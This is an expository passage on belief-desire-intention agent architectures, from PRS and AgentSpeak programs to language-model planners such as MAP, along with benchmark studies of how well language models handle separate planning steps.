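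PRS stays quick by comparing a recipe's conditions directly with the agent's beliefs, without drawing conclusions from those beliefs. Suppose a recipe requires a means of payment, and the agent has stored "I have a bank card" and "a bank card is a means of payment". The agent will not find the recipe applicable unless a metalevel recipe makes it combine the two beliefs. The agent overlooks the option for much the same reason that Cherniak's Smith overlooked the danger of his match.

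In return, PRS can guarantee how soon it will notice a change. Let *p* be the longest time that one basic action takes, *t* the time needed to find the recipes that fit one event, and *n* the largest number of events per second. If the longest delay is *R* seconds, up to *nR* events can arrive during it, and processing them takes *nRt* seconds. This gives *R* = *p* + *nRt*, or

*R* = *p* ÷ (1 − *nt*)

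If actions take up to 0.2 seconds and four events arrive each second, each taking 0.05 seconds to process, the agent notices every event within 0.25 seconds. If *nt*, the number of events per second multiplied by the processing time for each, reaches 1, the agent can no longer keep up. The guarantee covers only noticing an event, since deciding how to respond may take longer.

Georgeff and Ingrand ran PRS on a simulation of the space shuttle's reaction control system, the jets that control which way the shuttle points. PRS detected and recovered from most of the possible malfunctions. It chose between recipes using little more than their priority and what had triggered them. Georgeff and Ingrand remarked on how weak an agent's planning could be if its library of recipes was rich enough.

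### A short program, cycle by cycle

AgentSpeak makes it easier to see what such an agent does. The following Jason program is for an agent who wants a book and has a bank card but no library card:

```
has(bank_card).
!get(book).

+!get(book) : has(library_card)
    <- !reach(library); borrow(book).
+!get(book) : has(bank_card)
    <- !reach(bookstore); buy(book).
+!reach(Place) : at(Place)
    <- true.
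+!reach(Place) : not at(Place)
    <- walk(Place).
```

The first line is a belief and the second is a goal, as the exclamation mark shows. The rest are recipes, which AgentSpeak calls plans. Each plan begins with the event that triggers it, here a new goal. Its conditions come after the colon and its steps after the arrow. A step is either a subgoal, such as reaching the bookstore, or an action, such as buying the book.

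In each cycle, the agent takes one event and finds the *relevant* plans, those whose trigger matches it. It narrows these to the *applicable* plans, whose conditions hold according to its beliefs. It adopts one of them and then carries out one step of one intention.

| | First cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | New goal: get the book | New goal: reach the bookstore | New belief: at the bookstore |
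| Relevant plans | Borrow it; buy it | Do nothing; walk there | None |
| Applicable plans | Buy it | Walk there | None |
| Intention | Buy the book | Buy the book, by first walking to the bookstore | Buy the book |
| Step carried out | Set the goal of reaching the bookstore | Walk to the bookstore | Buy the book |

The agent keeps each intention as a stack of recipes. In the second cycle, it puts the recipe for walking on top of the recipe for buying, then returns to the buying recipe when it has finished walking.

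According to de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan (2020) in *BDI Agent Architectures*, the basic cycle has changed little in thirty years. They say that it includes both deliberation and means-end reasoning, but that in practice means-end reasoning amounts to adopting a ready-made recipe. In the book program, the programmer has therefore done most of the means-end reasoning in advance.

Jason agents still deliberate when they choose among applicable plans, but by default they take the first one in the program. If the agent also had a library card, it would go to the library every time, even on a day when the book was almost certainly out on loan. The programmer can replace this rule with one that compares the options. Some versions of the language have further support built in. AgentSpeak(XL) lets her give goals utilities and deadlines. AgentSpeak(RT) uses priorities and deadlines, and an agent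 that can't achieve all its goals in time uses the priorities to choose among the sets of goals it can finish.

Act-effect inference is missing. Nothing in the program describes what buying a book changes, so the agent can only act and then observe the result. This causes trouble when it makes a second decision before it has carried out the first. Suppose it has one rug, two rooms to furnish and this recipe:

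```
+!furnish(Room) : available(rug)
    <- !reach(Room); place(rug, Room).
```

In the first cycle, the agent adopts the recipe for the study. In the second, it turns to the living room, still believes the rug is available, and adopts the recipe again. Walker's agents sometimes planned to use a rug twice because they couldn't recall that it was no longer available. This agent has perfect recall but makes the same mistake because it never inferred this in the first place.

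The programmer can prevent it by making the first step of the recipe delete the belief that the rug is available. The agent carries out that step in the same cycle as it adopts the recipe, so the rug is no longer an option when it turns to the living room. But then the programmer has made the inference herself, and she also has to write a recipe that restores the belief if the agent gives up on the study.

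A Jason agent also has no compatibility filter. Suppose it wants to post a letter as well as buy the book. By default it alternates between its intentions, so it may walk to the bookstore, walk to the post office and then try to buy the book at the post office. The programmer can mark a recipe that the agent must finish before doing anything else, but then the agent can't interrupt it for more urgent work.

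Finally, the program has no test for whether the agent has achieved its goal. If a friend gives the agent the book on the way to the bookstore, it still buys another copy. De Silva and colleagues call such a goal *procedural*, because it commits the agent to doing something. A *declarative* goal commits the agent to bringing about a state of affairs, and the agent drops the goal as soon as it believes that state holds. Languages such as GOAL use declarative goals, and a Jason programmer can imitate them with extra recipes.

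### Looking ahead

An agent that chooses a recipe without working out its consequences may leave itself unable to achieve its goal. Suppose an agent has $20 in cash and wants a $15 book. It has two recipes for reaching the bookstore, taking a taxi for $10 and walking, and the taxi comes first in its program. It takes the taxi, arrives with $10 and can't buy the book. PRS responds to failure by trying each applicable recipe once, but this doesn't help here because the agent can't get the fare back.

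Looking ahead matters most when actions use up scarce resources, can't be reversed, or do damage if they fail. Sardina, de Silva and Padgham (2006) observed that BDI systems either had no built-in way to look ahead or had one that their designers had implemented without precisely defining its behavior. They extended the BDI language CAN to create CANPlan, in which the programmer marks the points where the agent should plan ahead.

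CANPlan uses *hierarchical task network* planning, which breaks goals into subgoals with recipes, much as a BDI agent does, but before the agent acts. At a point marked for planning, the agent with $20 would first consider the taxi, deduct the fare and find that it couldn't pay for the book. It would then backtrack, consider walking and find that this works. Changing its mind uses only computing time, because it hasn't yet gone anywhere.

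To do this, the agent needs to know that a taxi ride reduces its cash by $10. CANPlan therefore requires a description of each action's preconditions and effects, like the operators in STRIPS. The Jason program worked without these descriptions. CANPlan brings back act-effect inference to improve the choice between recipes.

The agent can't find a plan that its recipes don't allow, such as registering at the library, however far ahead it looks. To find one, it needs a planner that works from individual actions. The survey *Planning in BDI agents* covers both systems that use such planners to create new recipes and systems that use planning to choose among existing ones. It also notes that nearly all BDI languages assume that an agent can observe its whole environment. These languages allow for actions with more than one possible result, but the survey found only early work on using probabilities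 to plan for them.

CANPlan answers the objection that BDI agents can't look ahead, but the programmer still has to decide when they should. Planning everything in advance would bring back the delays that PRS avoided. When a failed attempt has only minor consequences, the agent may do better to try a recipe and see what happens.

### Redeciding from moment to moment

Other critics thought BDI agents planned too much. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, proposed building a robot from separate behaviours, each using the sensors and motors as needed. One behaviour might steer the robot away from obstacles while another moves it towards a door, with no central plan controlling either.

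Georgeff and Lansky accepted that this made robots quick to react, but objected that the work dealt almost entirely with navigation and low-level actions. They said nobody had shown how such a robot could postpone or abandon a task, or decide that another mattered more. Flakey partly combined the two approaches. Its recipe for avoiding obstacles could make it swerve while another recipe kept it on its route.

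Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, argued that planning is the wrong model even for people. He opposed the view that people's activity is organised because they construct plans and carry them out, an idea he traced to a 1960 book by the psychologists Miller, Galanter and Pribram. On his account, everyday life is almost wholly routine and people get through it by improvising. They do use plans, but a plan is only one of the things they might consult when deciding what to do now.

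Agre's alternative is "continually redeciding what to do". Bratman had argued that an agent with limited time can't do this, and Agre's answer was to reduce the computation it takes. Because one moment is usually much like the last, most of the reasons for acting stay the same. His program therefore maintains what he calls a *running argument*, recording what each conclusion depends on and updating only those whose reasons have changed.

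Suppose an agent of Agre's design is walking to the bookstore because it is open and she has a bank card. As long as both remain true, her program can keep the conclusion that she should go without deriving it again. If she learns that the bookstore has closed, the conclusion loses its support and she immediately reconsiders. Her program saves effort by storing the reasons for a decision, and any change in them can reopen it, whereas an IRMA agent saves effort by storing the decision itself and limiting what can reopen it.

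Agre also wanted agents to represent things by their relation to the agent and its current task. For example, an agent would keep track of "the rug I am carrying" without needing to know which particular rug it is. He and David Chapman used this idea in Pengi, a program that plays a video game by working out its best move afresh at each moment, without elaborate calculation.

Agre's running arguments weaken the case for intentions to the extent that it rests on the time thinking takes. In Schut and Wooldridge's Tileworld, constant reconsideration helped in a fast-changing world when planning took no time. Agre's method should therefore work well as long as life is as routine as he says, but an agent that constantly met new problems would have few old reasons to reuse.

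Bratman's other argument for intentions, that they help agents coordinate, is harder for Agre to answer. If two people agree to meet at the airport tomorrow, each has to rely today on what the other will do. An agent who redecides from moment to moment may well turn up, since her reasons will probably still hold, but she can't treat the meeting as settled when she arranges the rest of her day.

The dispute is partly about what counts as planning. Agre complained that any human activity, looked at in the right way, could be described as planning. A year later, Georgeff and Ingrand wrote that choosing a course of action on the basis of any information, "no matter how meager", is a form of planning. By that definition, Agre's agents plan too. His criticism applies best to programs that work out a complete sequence of actions and then execute it, an approach that Georgeff and his colleagues had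 also rejected.

### Too many attitudes or too few

Critics have also questioned the number of attitudes in BDI designs. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, report that decision theorists and planning researchers doubted whether an agent needed all three attitudes (beliefs, desires and intentions), while sociologists and researchers who study groups of artificial agents doubted whether three were enough.

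Rao and Georgeff defended all three with an example from air traffic control. They were involved in a system called OASIS, then on trial at Sydney airport, which had one agent for each arriving aircraft and others to model the wind and decide the landing order. They argued roughly as follows:

- The system needs beliefs because only some aircraft report the wind, at some times and places. It has to remember these reports, since no single observation gives it the whole picture.
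- It needs desires because it has several objectives, such as landing one aircraft at 19:00, landing another at 19:01 and making the most of the runway, and it may be unable to achieve them all.
- It needs intentions because the wind can change while it is working out the landing order. If it started again after every change, it might never finish in time to act. If it never reconsidered, it might keep to an order that had become impossible.

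In OASIS, the agent responsible for the landing order keeps to it until all the aircraft have landed or it believes that the next one can't arrive on time. It doesn't recalculate when the wind changes if every aircraft can still keep to its schedule. The aircraft agents also save effort, because the programmers did some of the deliberation in advance. An aircraft could arrive on time by flying low at full speed, but its recipes contain only the trajectories that use the least fuel.

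The argument for intentions assumes that an agent can instantly recognise a significant change. A filter override has to do this, and it is difficult to do well. The argument also shows less than Bratman claimed. It gives an agent a reason to store its latest decision, but the agent could do that without using the decision to rule out other options or to prompt further means-end reasoning.

It also does not show that an agent must store each attitude separately. Rao and Georgeff accept that a system could work out its objectives when it needs them, and that we can describe a system in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions without building it from those parts. They recommend separate parts because these make a system easier to build, check and explain. They report that when plans replaced older program rules in an air combat simulation, changing the pilots' tactics took less than a day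 instead of two months. This is a good practical reason for the design, although other ways of organising the rules might also have helped.

Some critics thought three attitudes (belief, desire and intention) were too few. Rao and Georgeff conceded this and claimed only that the three are necessary. Other researchers have since added obligations. An agent that has promised to return a book may have no desire to return it, so representing the promise as another desire is awkward.

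### Learning and cooperation

*The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency* (1999), by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, records a panel on other objections to the model, held at a workshop on agent architectures. They suggest that the model may be "somewhat dated", since its principles had hardly changed since the mid-1980s. They asked the panelists to consider two limitations. The basic model seemed unsuited to systems that must learn and adapt, and its architecture did not explicitly provide for dealing with other agents.

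Martha Pollack replied that the critics needed to specify what they were criticising. In the broadest sense, a BDI design is one that uses beliefs, desires and intentions in any way. IRMA adds Bratman's claim that existing intentions should narrow the options an agent considers. PRS is a programming tool that designers can use with or without that claim. An agent written in Jason, which descends from PRS, can therefore lack a compatibility filter and still be a BDI agent.

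Pollack then defended IRMA by arguing that a claim about how intentions focus reasoning only has to be compatible with learning and cooperation, not explain them. She saw no evidence that it was incompatible. This is a fair answer to the objection that BDI agents *can't* learn, but it is less useful to engineers, who still have to add a way of learning to a system that comes without one.

Milind Tambe thought engineers could borrow from Soar, an architecture based on research into human cognition. Soar chooses *operators*, which resemble recipes, and Tambe matched its parts to those of a BDI agent. A selected operator is an intention, the current state contains the beliefs, and the rules for ending an operator determine how committed the agent is. Soar could also learn by storing the results of its problem-solving for later use, something the BDI systems of the time apparently could not do.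 Tambe had also borrowed from BDI research, using theories of joint intention and shared plans to build a system for teamwork in Soar. The match between the two architectures supports Pollack's view that learning and cooperation are compatible with intentions. Researchers have since combined BDI agents with machine learning, including language models.

Pollack was more worried about gaps in the reasoning itself. An IRMA agent adopts partial plans, so it has to decide when to fill in the details, and she knew of no research on how it should do this. She also wanted better methods for means-end reasoning that take existing plans into account. Without them, an agent can make mistakes like walking from the bookstore to the post office before buying its book.

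### Logics and running programs

Rao and Georgeff reported in 1995 that many system builders thought logics of belief, desire and intention had "little relevance in practice". Some of these logics lack a complete set of axioms, so some truths cannot be proved from their axioms, and computing with them can be impractically slow.

Rao and Georgeff agreed that an agent shouldn't prove theorems in a BDI logic while it acts, because a proof could take unlimited time. They made three simplifications to get a practical system. The system stores only simple facts about the present, without "or" or "if". It represents what the agent could do as recipes, and the agent's intentions as stacks of recipes it has adopted. Designers can still use the logic beforehand to specify how an agent should behave and check that it will.

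This reply separates describing an agent from running one, but leaves open whether the description still fits after the simplifications. The 1999 panel was still asking how to bring theory and practice closer together. It pointed out that BDI programming, unlike logic programming, had no well-understood model of how a program computes its answers. Pollack thought formal work would have little effect unless it supported particular algorithms.

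AgentSpeak partly supplies the missing model. Researchers have written exact rules for every step of its cycle and used them to check programs automatically. But under these rules, intending something just means having a recipe for it on a stack, and such intentions lack some of the properties that Rao and Georgeff's logic requires. For example, an agent's intentions must be consistent with one another. The Jason agent broke this requirement when it adopted two recipes for the same rug, and its interpreter had no rule to prevent it.

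## The three steps in language-model agents

The Jason agent twice adopted the recipe for its one rug because its programmer hadn't written the act-effect inference into the program. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict how a text continues, can make that inference without a programmer writing it in. Given a description of the furniture in ordinary English, the model can list options, choose one and work out what is left. But it has no fixed cycle either, so it may leave out a step.

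### One stream of text

Suppose someone asks a model to put one piece of furniture in the study and one in the living room. The choices are a green rug worth 56 points, a lamp worth 30 and a chair worth 20. The model might write:

> I could use the rug, the lamp or the chair for the study. The rug is worth the most, so I'll put it there. That leaves the lamp and the chair for the living room, and the lamp is worth more.

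The first sentence is means-end reasoning and the second is deliberation. "That leaves the lamp and the chair" is act-effect inference. The model produces all of it the same way, by repeatedly adding a word or part of a word to the text so far. It has no separate store of intentions, so the decision about the rug is only a sentence in the text. It can influence the choice for the living room because later words depend on earlier ones.

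If the model went straight from the second sentence to the living room, it might still avoid the rug, because the text records that the rug is in the study. But it would have to make the inference while listing its new options, and a reader couldn't tell beforehand whether it would do so.

An agent also has to act on its decisions. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes systems such as AutoGPT, in which one model breaks a goal into tasks, carries them out and judges its own performance. *Augmenting large language models with psychologically grounded models of causal reasoning* explains a design called ReAct, in which the model alternates between writing out its reasoning and acting. The result of each action goes into the text before the model reasons again. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, notes that looking things up in this way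 can reduce invented facts, but that the loop can run indefinitely unless something stops it.

A ReAct agent can often observe what its action changed instead of inferring it. But like the Jason agent, it can go wrong if it makes a second decision before carrying out the first.

A model may also perform a step when asked to but not when a task requires it. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) reports that models often planned routes between rooms with no connecting door, although they correctly rejected the same routes when asked about them separately. This gave the researchers a reason to ask models about each step separately.

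### Splitting the steps into separate calls

A designer can call the same model several times with different instructions, or combine it with other programs. In SayCan, a robot system, a language model proposes what to do and a separate learned function estimates whether the robot can do it. Other designers have used a language model to describe how the world responds to actions, and a search program then uses that description to plan.

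Mondal and colleagues' Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) has six modules. In the main experiments, each module was a copy of GPT-4 with its own instructions and usually two or three examples.

| Module | What it does | Corresponding step |
|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | Sets an intermediate goal | Means-end reasoning |
| Actor | Proposes two actions | Means-end reasoning |
| Monitor | Rejects actions that break the rules, and explains why | Checking preconditions |
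| Predictor | Describes the situation after an action | Act-effect inference |
| Evaluator | Estimates how far that situation is from the goal | Deliberation |
| Orchestrator | Checks whether the agent has reached the goal | Deciding when to stop |

The Monitor comes between proposing and weighing actions, like IRMA's compatibility filter, but it checks an action against the rules of the task rather than the agent's other intentions.

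One of the test problems was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks of different sizes between three pegs. Mondal and colleagues disguised it as three lists of numbers so that GPT-4 couldn't rely on descriptions of the puzzle in its training data. Only the last number in a list can move, and it can join another list only if it is larger than every number there. List A starts with 0, 1 and 2, and the goal is to have them in the same order in list C. The first cycle could go like this:

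1. The TaskDecomposer works out that 0 has to reach C first and that 1 and 2 are in the way. It sets the intermediate goal of leaving 0 in A and having 1 and 2 in B.
2. The Actor proposes moving 2 to B or moving 2 to C.
3. The Monitor accepts both moves. It would have rejected moving 1, because 2 comes after it in the list.
4. The Predictor writes out the three lists as they would be after each move.
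5. The Evaluator estimates how many more moves each position needs. The correct answers are three if 2 goes to B, where it would block 1, and two if it goes to C.
6. The planner adds "move 2 to C" to its plan. The Orchestrator finds that the intermediate goal isn't yet met, so the cycle starts again from the predicted position.

The planner treats its prediction as the new situation, even though no number has moved in a real list yet. An error by the Predictor would therefore affect every later step.

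The Evaluator is less reliable than step 5 suggests. GPT-4 wrote its scoring rule, which sums each number's distance from its correct place in a list and adds a penalty for each number in the wrong list. With a one-point penalty, moving 2 to B scores 3 and moving it to C scores 4. Lower is better, so the rule gives the wrong move the better score. GPT-4 also wrote that the rule never overestimates the number of moves needed, but here it gives 4 when 2 moves are enough.

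Looking further ahead helps. MAP normally looked two moves ahead, with the Actor proposing two follow-ups to each first move. If MAP finds the best-scoring follow-up to each, the two first moves tie at 2 points and it picks one at random. In one set of trials, MAP solved 55% of the three-disk problems when it looked one move ahead, 72% with two and 69% with three.

### What the modular planner achieved

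Mondal and colleagues compared MAP with five other ways of using GPT-4: asking it directly, giving it solved examples, giving it examples with written reasoning ("chain of thought"), having several copies debate, and using "tree of thoughts", which also searches through possible steps but divides the work between fewer modules. The table shows the percentage of problems each method solved without an illegal move.

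| Task | Direct | Examples | Chain of thought | Debate | Tree of thoughts | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route to the larger reward | 54 | 91 | 91 | 73 | 55 | **100** |
| Shortest route, four steps | 20 | 42 | 47 | 39 | 50 | **95** |
| Route after a door is locked | 54 | 38 | 69 | 38 | 33 | **85** |
| Route after rewards change | 31 | **54** | **54** | 46 | 36 | 48 |
| Tower of Hanoi, three disks | 11 | 46 | 42 | 25 | 6 | **74** |
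| Tower of Hanoi, four disks | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | **24** |
| Transporting packages | 7 | 12 | 17 | 16 | – | **24** |
| Stacking blocks, with misleading names | 0.2 | 8 | 11 | 7 | – | **27** |

Tree of thoughts was too expensive to run on all the package and block problems. On smaller samples, it solved 10% of the package problems and 0.6% of the block problems, compared with 53% and 35% for MAP. On questions that require several facts, such as whether Aristotle owned a laptop, MAP scored 88%, chain of thought 85% and people 87%.

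MAP clearly did better than the alternatives on most tasks, but only the Tower of Hanoi used all six modules. The route problems needed no TaskDecomposer, and no separate Predictor because choosing a room already determines where the agent will be. The package and block problems used no search. MAP did worse only on the routes with changed rewards, where the gap of six percentage points amounts to less than one of the 13 problems.

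To see what the modules contributed, Mondal and colleagues removed some of them and ran the three-disk problems again.

| Version | Problems solved | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Complete planner | 74% | 0% |
| Without the TaskDecomposer | 50% | 0% |
| Without tree search | 32% | 0% |
| Without the Monitor | 27% | 31% |

Removing the Monitor reduced performance the most. Without it, the planner made illegal moves about as often as GPT-4 did when asked directly (30%), and the scoring counts any plan with an illegal move as a failure. The Actor could evidently propose good moves but couldn't reliably avoid illegal ones.

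Removing the search took away both the comparison between options and the predictions it needs, so the result can't show how much deliberation and act-effect inference each contributed. The planner presumably still needed a prediction to keep track of its position after each move, as the package and block versions did. Nobody ran MAP with only the Predictor or only the Evaluator removed.

MAP's failures give better evidence about the separate steps. In one run, MAP failed 6 of 24 problems. The TaskDecomposer set a bad intermediate goal in two of them. In all six, the Actor failed at least once to propose a move that made progress, and the Evaluator failed at least once to select one. The Predictor, Monitor and Orchestrator made no mistakes. On this puzzle, GPT-4 had trouble finding and weighing options but not predicting what a move would change. However, these effects were very simple to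 predict, because each move only transfers one number between two lists.

MAP used about 149 calls and 109,000 input tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, compared with one call and about 800 tokens for GPT-4 with examples. A version that stored and reused repeated answers needed 42 calls and did just as well. Tree of thoughts made 46 calls and solved only 6% of the problems, so the number of calls doesn't explain MAP's success. The TaskDecomposer's strategy for choosing intermediate goals doesn't explain it either, because the best of the direct, example and chain-of-thought versions solved 50% when given the same strategy.

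The later journal version of this work, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, concludes that models can often perform each component process on its own but struggle to coordinate them. These experiments used GPT-4 and, in one comparison, the smaller Llama3-70B. They are good evidence that separate calls helped models of that generation, but newer models may gain less because they plan much better without help.

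### Testing one step at a time

A failed plan doesn't show which step went wrong. *ACPBench* (2024) therefore tests the parts of planning separately, with yes/no and multiple-choice questions on seven tasks. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) removes the suggested answers and adds an eighth task, choosing an action that brings the goal closer. It has 130 questions for each task, drawn from 13 kinds of planning problem.

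Two of the tasks use STRIPS operators directly. In one, the model must list every action whose preconditions currently hold. In the other, it must list every fact a given action makes true and every fact it makes false.

One question tests whether the model can predict the state that follows an action. A package and a truck are at the same place, and the model has to say what changes when the package is loaded into the truck. The correct answer is that the package is in the truck and no longer at that place.

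Listing the possible actions isn't quite means-end reasoning, because the question includes no goal. An agent that wants to deliver one package doesn't need to know about every other package it could load. But it must avoid proposing impossible actions, a weakness of the older models that Kokel and colleagues tested. OpenAI's o1-preview gave a completely correct list of possible actions 44% of the time and a correct list of effects 89% of the time. The figures for GPT-4o were 25% and 78%. One missing action made the whole answer wrong. With partial credit, o1-preview's score for possible actions rose to 57%.

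Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report more recent scores in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They tested models that anyone can download, with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The table shows results for two of the models when they wrote out their reasoning.

| Question | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions are possible now? | 39% | 35% |
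| What does this action change? | 76% | 78% |
| Which step is the first impossible one in this plan? | 93% | 93% |
| Which fact can never become true? | 57% | 47% |
| Which fact must become true on the way to the goal? | 54% | 58% |
| Which action can never become possible? | 7% | 8% |

The model can evidently keep track of the effects that matter to a plan more reliably than it can list all of them. It predicted an action's effects correctly 76% of the time. If errors were independent, it would get through five actions without a mistake only 25% of the time at that rate. Yet it found the first impossible step in 93% of faulty plans, which usually requires following the effects of earlier steps.

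Offering possible answers makes the questions much easier. On average, the models that Huang and colleagues tested succeeded 16% of the time when they had to list the possible actions, and 79% when they had to choose a possible action from four suggestions. For effects, the figures were 46% and 83%. Some of the gap comes from guessing and from the demand for complete lists, but the rest suggests that these models are better at recognising an option than at finding one. A multiple-choice test therefore measures little of means-end reasoning, because the test's writer has already found the options.

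Huang and colleagues also asked whether a single planning ability could account for the pattern of right and wrong answers. Two abilities fitted better, and a model needed both:

probability of a correct answer = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much of each a question demands, and σ turns each difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A model with a 90% chance on the first part and a 20% chance on the second answers correctly 18% of the time, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other.

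The first ability mattered most for questions about which actions are possible now, what an action changes and whether a plan works, though listing possible actions also drew somewhat on the second ability. The second mattered most for questions about what could ever become true or possible. Larger models and written reasoning improved the first ability but hardly affected the second.

These scores don't show that language models can't plan, because Huang and colleagues didn't test the largest commercial models, which they acknowledge might behave differently. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave leading models 360 newly created planning problems and checked every plan with a program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, the best conventional planner solved 234, and GPT-5 did about as well as the conventional planners. This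 study scored whole plans, so its results don't show how the models found their options or whether they predicted each effect correctly.

### Facts in the text, in a store and in the weights

Walker's rule allows an agent to draw a conclusion only from accessible premises. A language model can get a premise from its context window (the text it can take into account at one time), an outside store that the agent searches, or its weights (the numbers that training has adjusted).

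Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, illustrate the difference with a false sentence, "The new CEO of Google is Costin Bădică." If a user adds this to the stored facts of a traditional knowledge-based program, the program will reason from it until someone removes it. If a user puts it in a language model's prompt, the model can use it to write a welcome email, but it won't affect the next user's conversation. Changing the model's weights requires further training, which is expensive and can alter other things.

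A language-model agent usually has to record its decisions in its context or a memory store, because its weights don't change while it works. If it decides to put the green rug in the study, its weights can supply the general knowledge that a rug can't be in two rooms at once, but not the fact that this rug is already assigned to the study.

Searching a store can fail in much the same way as Walker's memory of the eggs. Suppose the agent has saved two notes, "We have a green rug" and, later, "We put the green rug in the study". A search for living-room furniture might return only the first, and the agent would then plan to use the rug again. Nowaczyk recommends recording where each stored fact came from and how recent it is. This would help the model choose between the two notes if it saw both, but not if the search missed the second.

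Disguising the names in a planning problem can help separate the facts in a model's weights from the facts in the text. When a problem is about trucks and packages, a model can draw on what it learned about them in training. Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the meaningful names, so that models had to rely on the rules given in the problem. The models solved fewer problems, though Gemini 3.1 Pro was still competitive with the best conventional planners. Knowledge in the weights evidently helped, but at least one model could plan well without familiar names.

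Huang and colleagues looked for information that models contain but don't use. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid, and compared its accuracy with the model's own. The classifier was right 66% of the time and the models 50%. The classifier was right and the model wrong in 32% of all cases, and in 45% of questions about what an action changes.

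These cases resemble a stored premise that an agent can't reach, but the comparison is imperfect for two reasons. First, the classifier was trained on correct answers to these questions, so it may have learned patterns that the model never uses in its reasoning. Second, if the classifier could distinguish facts the model lacks from facts it has but fails to use, supplying the facts should help mainly where the classifier is also wrong. Supplying them corrected 14% of the failures where the classifier was also wrong and 12% of those where it was right, which is no clear difference.

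In a more direct experiment, Huang and colleagues put the missing premises into the text. When they asked Qwen3.5-27B which fact can never become true, they also gave it a list of the facts that could, which they had worked out with a conventional planner.

| Text added to the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| About half of the facts that can become true | 37% |
| All of them | 70% |

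The partial list was accurate but hurt performance overall, probably because the model treated a fact's absence from the list as a sign that the fact could never become true. A list altered to support a wrong answer lowered the score by 23 percentage points. Irrelevant text of the same length did not change the score.

In Design-World, true and relevant reminders could do harm by making other facts inaccessible. The harm here came from the content of the added text, not its length, so there is no sign that the text displaced other facts. Much longer texts might have a different effect. Supplying premises also had limited benefit. The complete list raised the score on the question about impossible actions only from 7% to 10%, and a similar list didn't help with facts that must become true on the way to the goal.

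The model had more trouble producing the list for itself. When Huang and colleagues asked it to write a program to search through the possibilities, its score on the first question fell to 35%, mostly because the programs described the problem incorrectly. Whenever a program's search was correct, the model used the result correctly.

They also let the model keep notes in files, including what it had already checked and which options it had ruled out. Qwen3.5-27B answered 54% of questions correctly this way, compared with 62% when it wrote out its reasoning and 48% when it answered directly. In one case from an earlier run, a model had to name an action that could never become possible. It assumed that the only airport was the one where the plane started, made a note to check whether any other location could be an airport, never did so, and named a flight that the plane could have made immediately.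 The problem's list of other airports was in the text throughout, so having a fact available doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

### Putting a language model inside a BDI agent

BDI architectures can keep track of premises and decisions outside the language model. Nowaczyk treats the agent's memory and picture of the world as its beliefs, its goals and the limits on how it may pursue them as its desires, and the plans and tool calls it has adopted as its intentions. The model may suggest beliefs and plans, but a separate program decides whether to adopt them, checks that they still make sense and determines when to reconsider.

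His main example is an agent that looks after the batteries in a fleet of vehicles. When a battery overheats, the agent uses a language model to generate a possible explanation, recent fast charging and hot weather, and to propose a simulation. Other components check that the explanation fits known faults and that the agent has permission to run the simulation. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent limits the vehicle's power, an action it can reverse, and alerts a person. If any check fails, it does nothing to the vehicle and asks a person to take over.

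The simulation performs act-effect inference before the agent makes a choice, using a dedicated program instead of the language model. The conditions for reconsidering, such as new evidence or a precondition that no longer holds, resemble IRMA's filter override. Nowaczyk supports this proposed design with engineering principles, not a comparison with simpler agents. In MAP, a separate check on proposed actions improved GPT-4's results, which gives some empirical support for one part of the design, but MAP's Monitor was itself a language model.

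*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys systems that use machine learning for one or more parts of a BDI agent. According to the survey, researchers propose dozens of new systems of this kind every year. It also includes agents whose designers never mention BDI, if the agents' parts correspond to those of a BDI agent. For example, an agent that keeps a written description of its surroundings can count as having beliefs. This makes the survey useful for comparing designs, but the number of systems in it doesn't show how many engineers have chosen a BDI architecture.

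Agiollo and Omicini want designers to keep beliefs, desires and intentions as explicit parts of an agent. Like Ricci and colleagues, who propose using generative models at key points in a BDI cycle, they worry that engineers will drop these concepts once a language model seems to work without them. They accept that dropping them might do no harm in a simple system with few agents, but argue that it weakens the engineering of larger systems.

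The cycle they use as a reference has functions for revising beliefs, generating options and filtering them into intentions. Like the AgentSpeak cycle, it has none for predicting what an action will change. Suppose a designer added a language model to the Jason program for getting a book, to suggest a new recipe when none applied, and it suggested registering at the library. To check this before setting out, the agent would need to know what registering requires and what it changes. The designer would have to write this information down, as in CANPlan, or rely on the model to predict it.

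## Are the three steps separable?

An agent that checks a suggested recipe by predicting its effects is already making act-effect inferences while it looks for options. The division into three steps might therefore describe what an agent has to work out without describing how it does so. To say that the steps are separable can mean four things:

- They differ in concept, so finding an option isn't the same as choosing it or working out what it will change.
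- They use different premises.
- A designer can limit or improve one step without affecting the others.
- They run as separate processes, such as different programs or different systems in the brain.

An agent could carry out all three steps in a single process even if the steps differed in every other way. Similarly, one shopkeeper can order stock, set prices and keep the accounts, even though these jobs require different information and the shopkeeper may be good at one and bad at another.

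### The argument for separating them

Most of the argument comes from Walker's furniture task and the architecture behind it.

| Premise | What it supports |
|---|---|
| One step ends in an option, one in an intention and one in a belief | The steps differ in concept |
| Each step depends on a different particular fact, such as owning the rug, its value or the agreement to use it | They use different premises |
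| An agent can forget one of these facts and remember the others | One step can fail without the others |
| Reminding an agent of one fact can repair one step and not another | A designer can improve the steps independently |
| IRMA has one process for finding options and another for weighing them | Two of the steps can run as separate processes |

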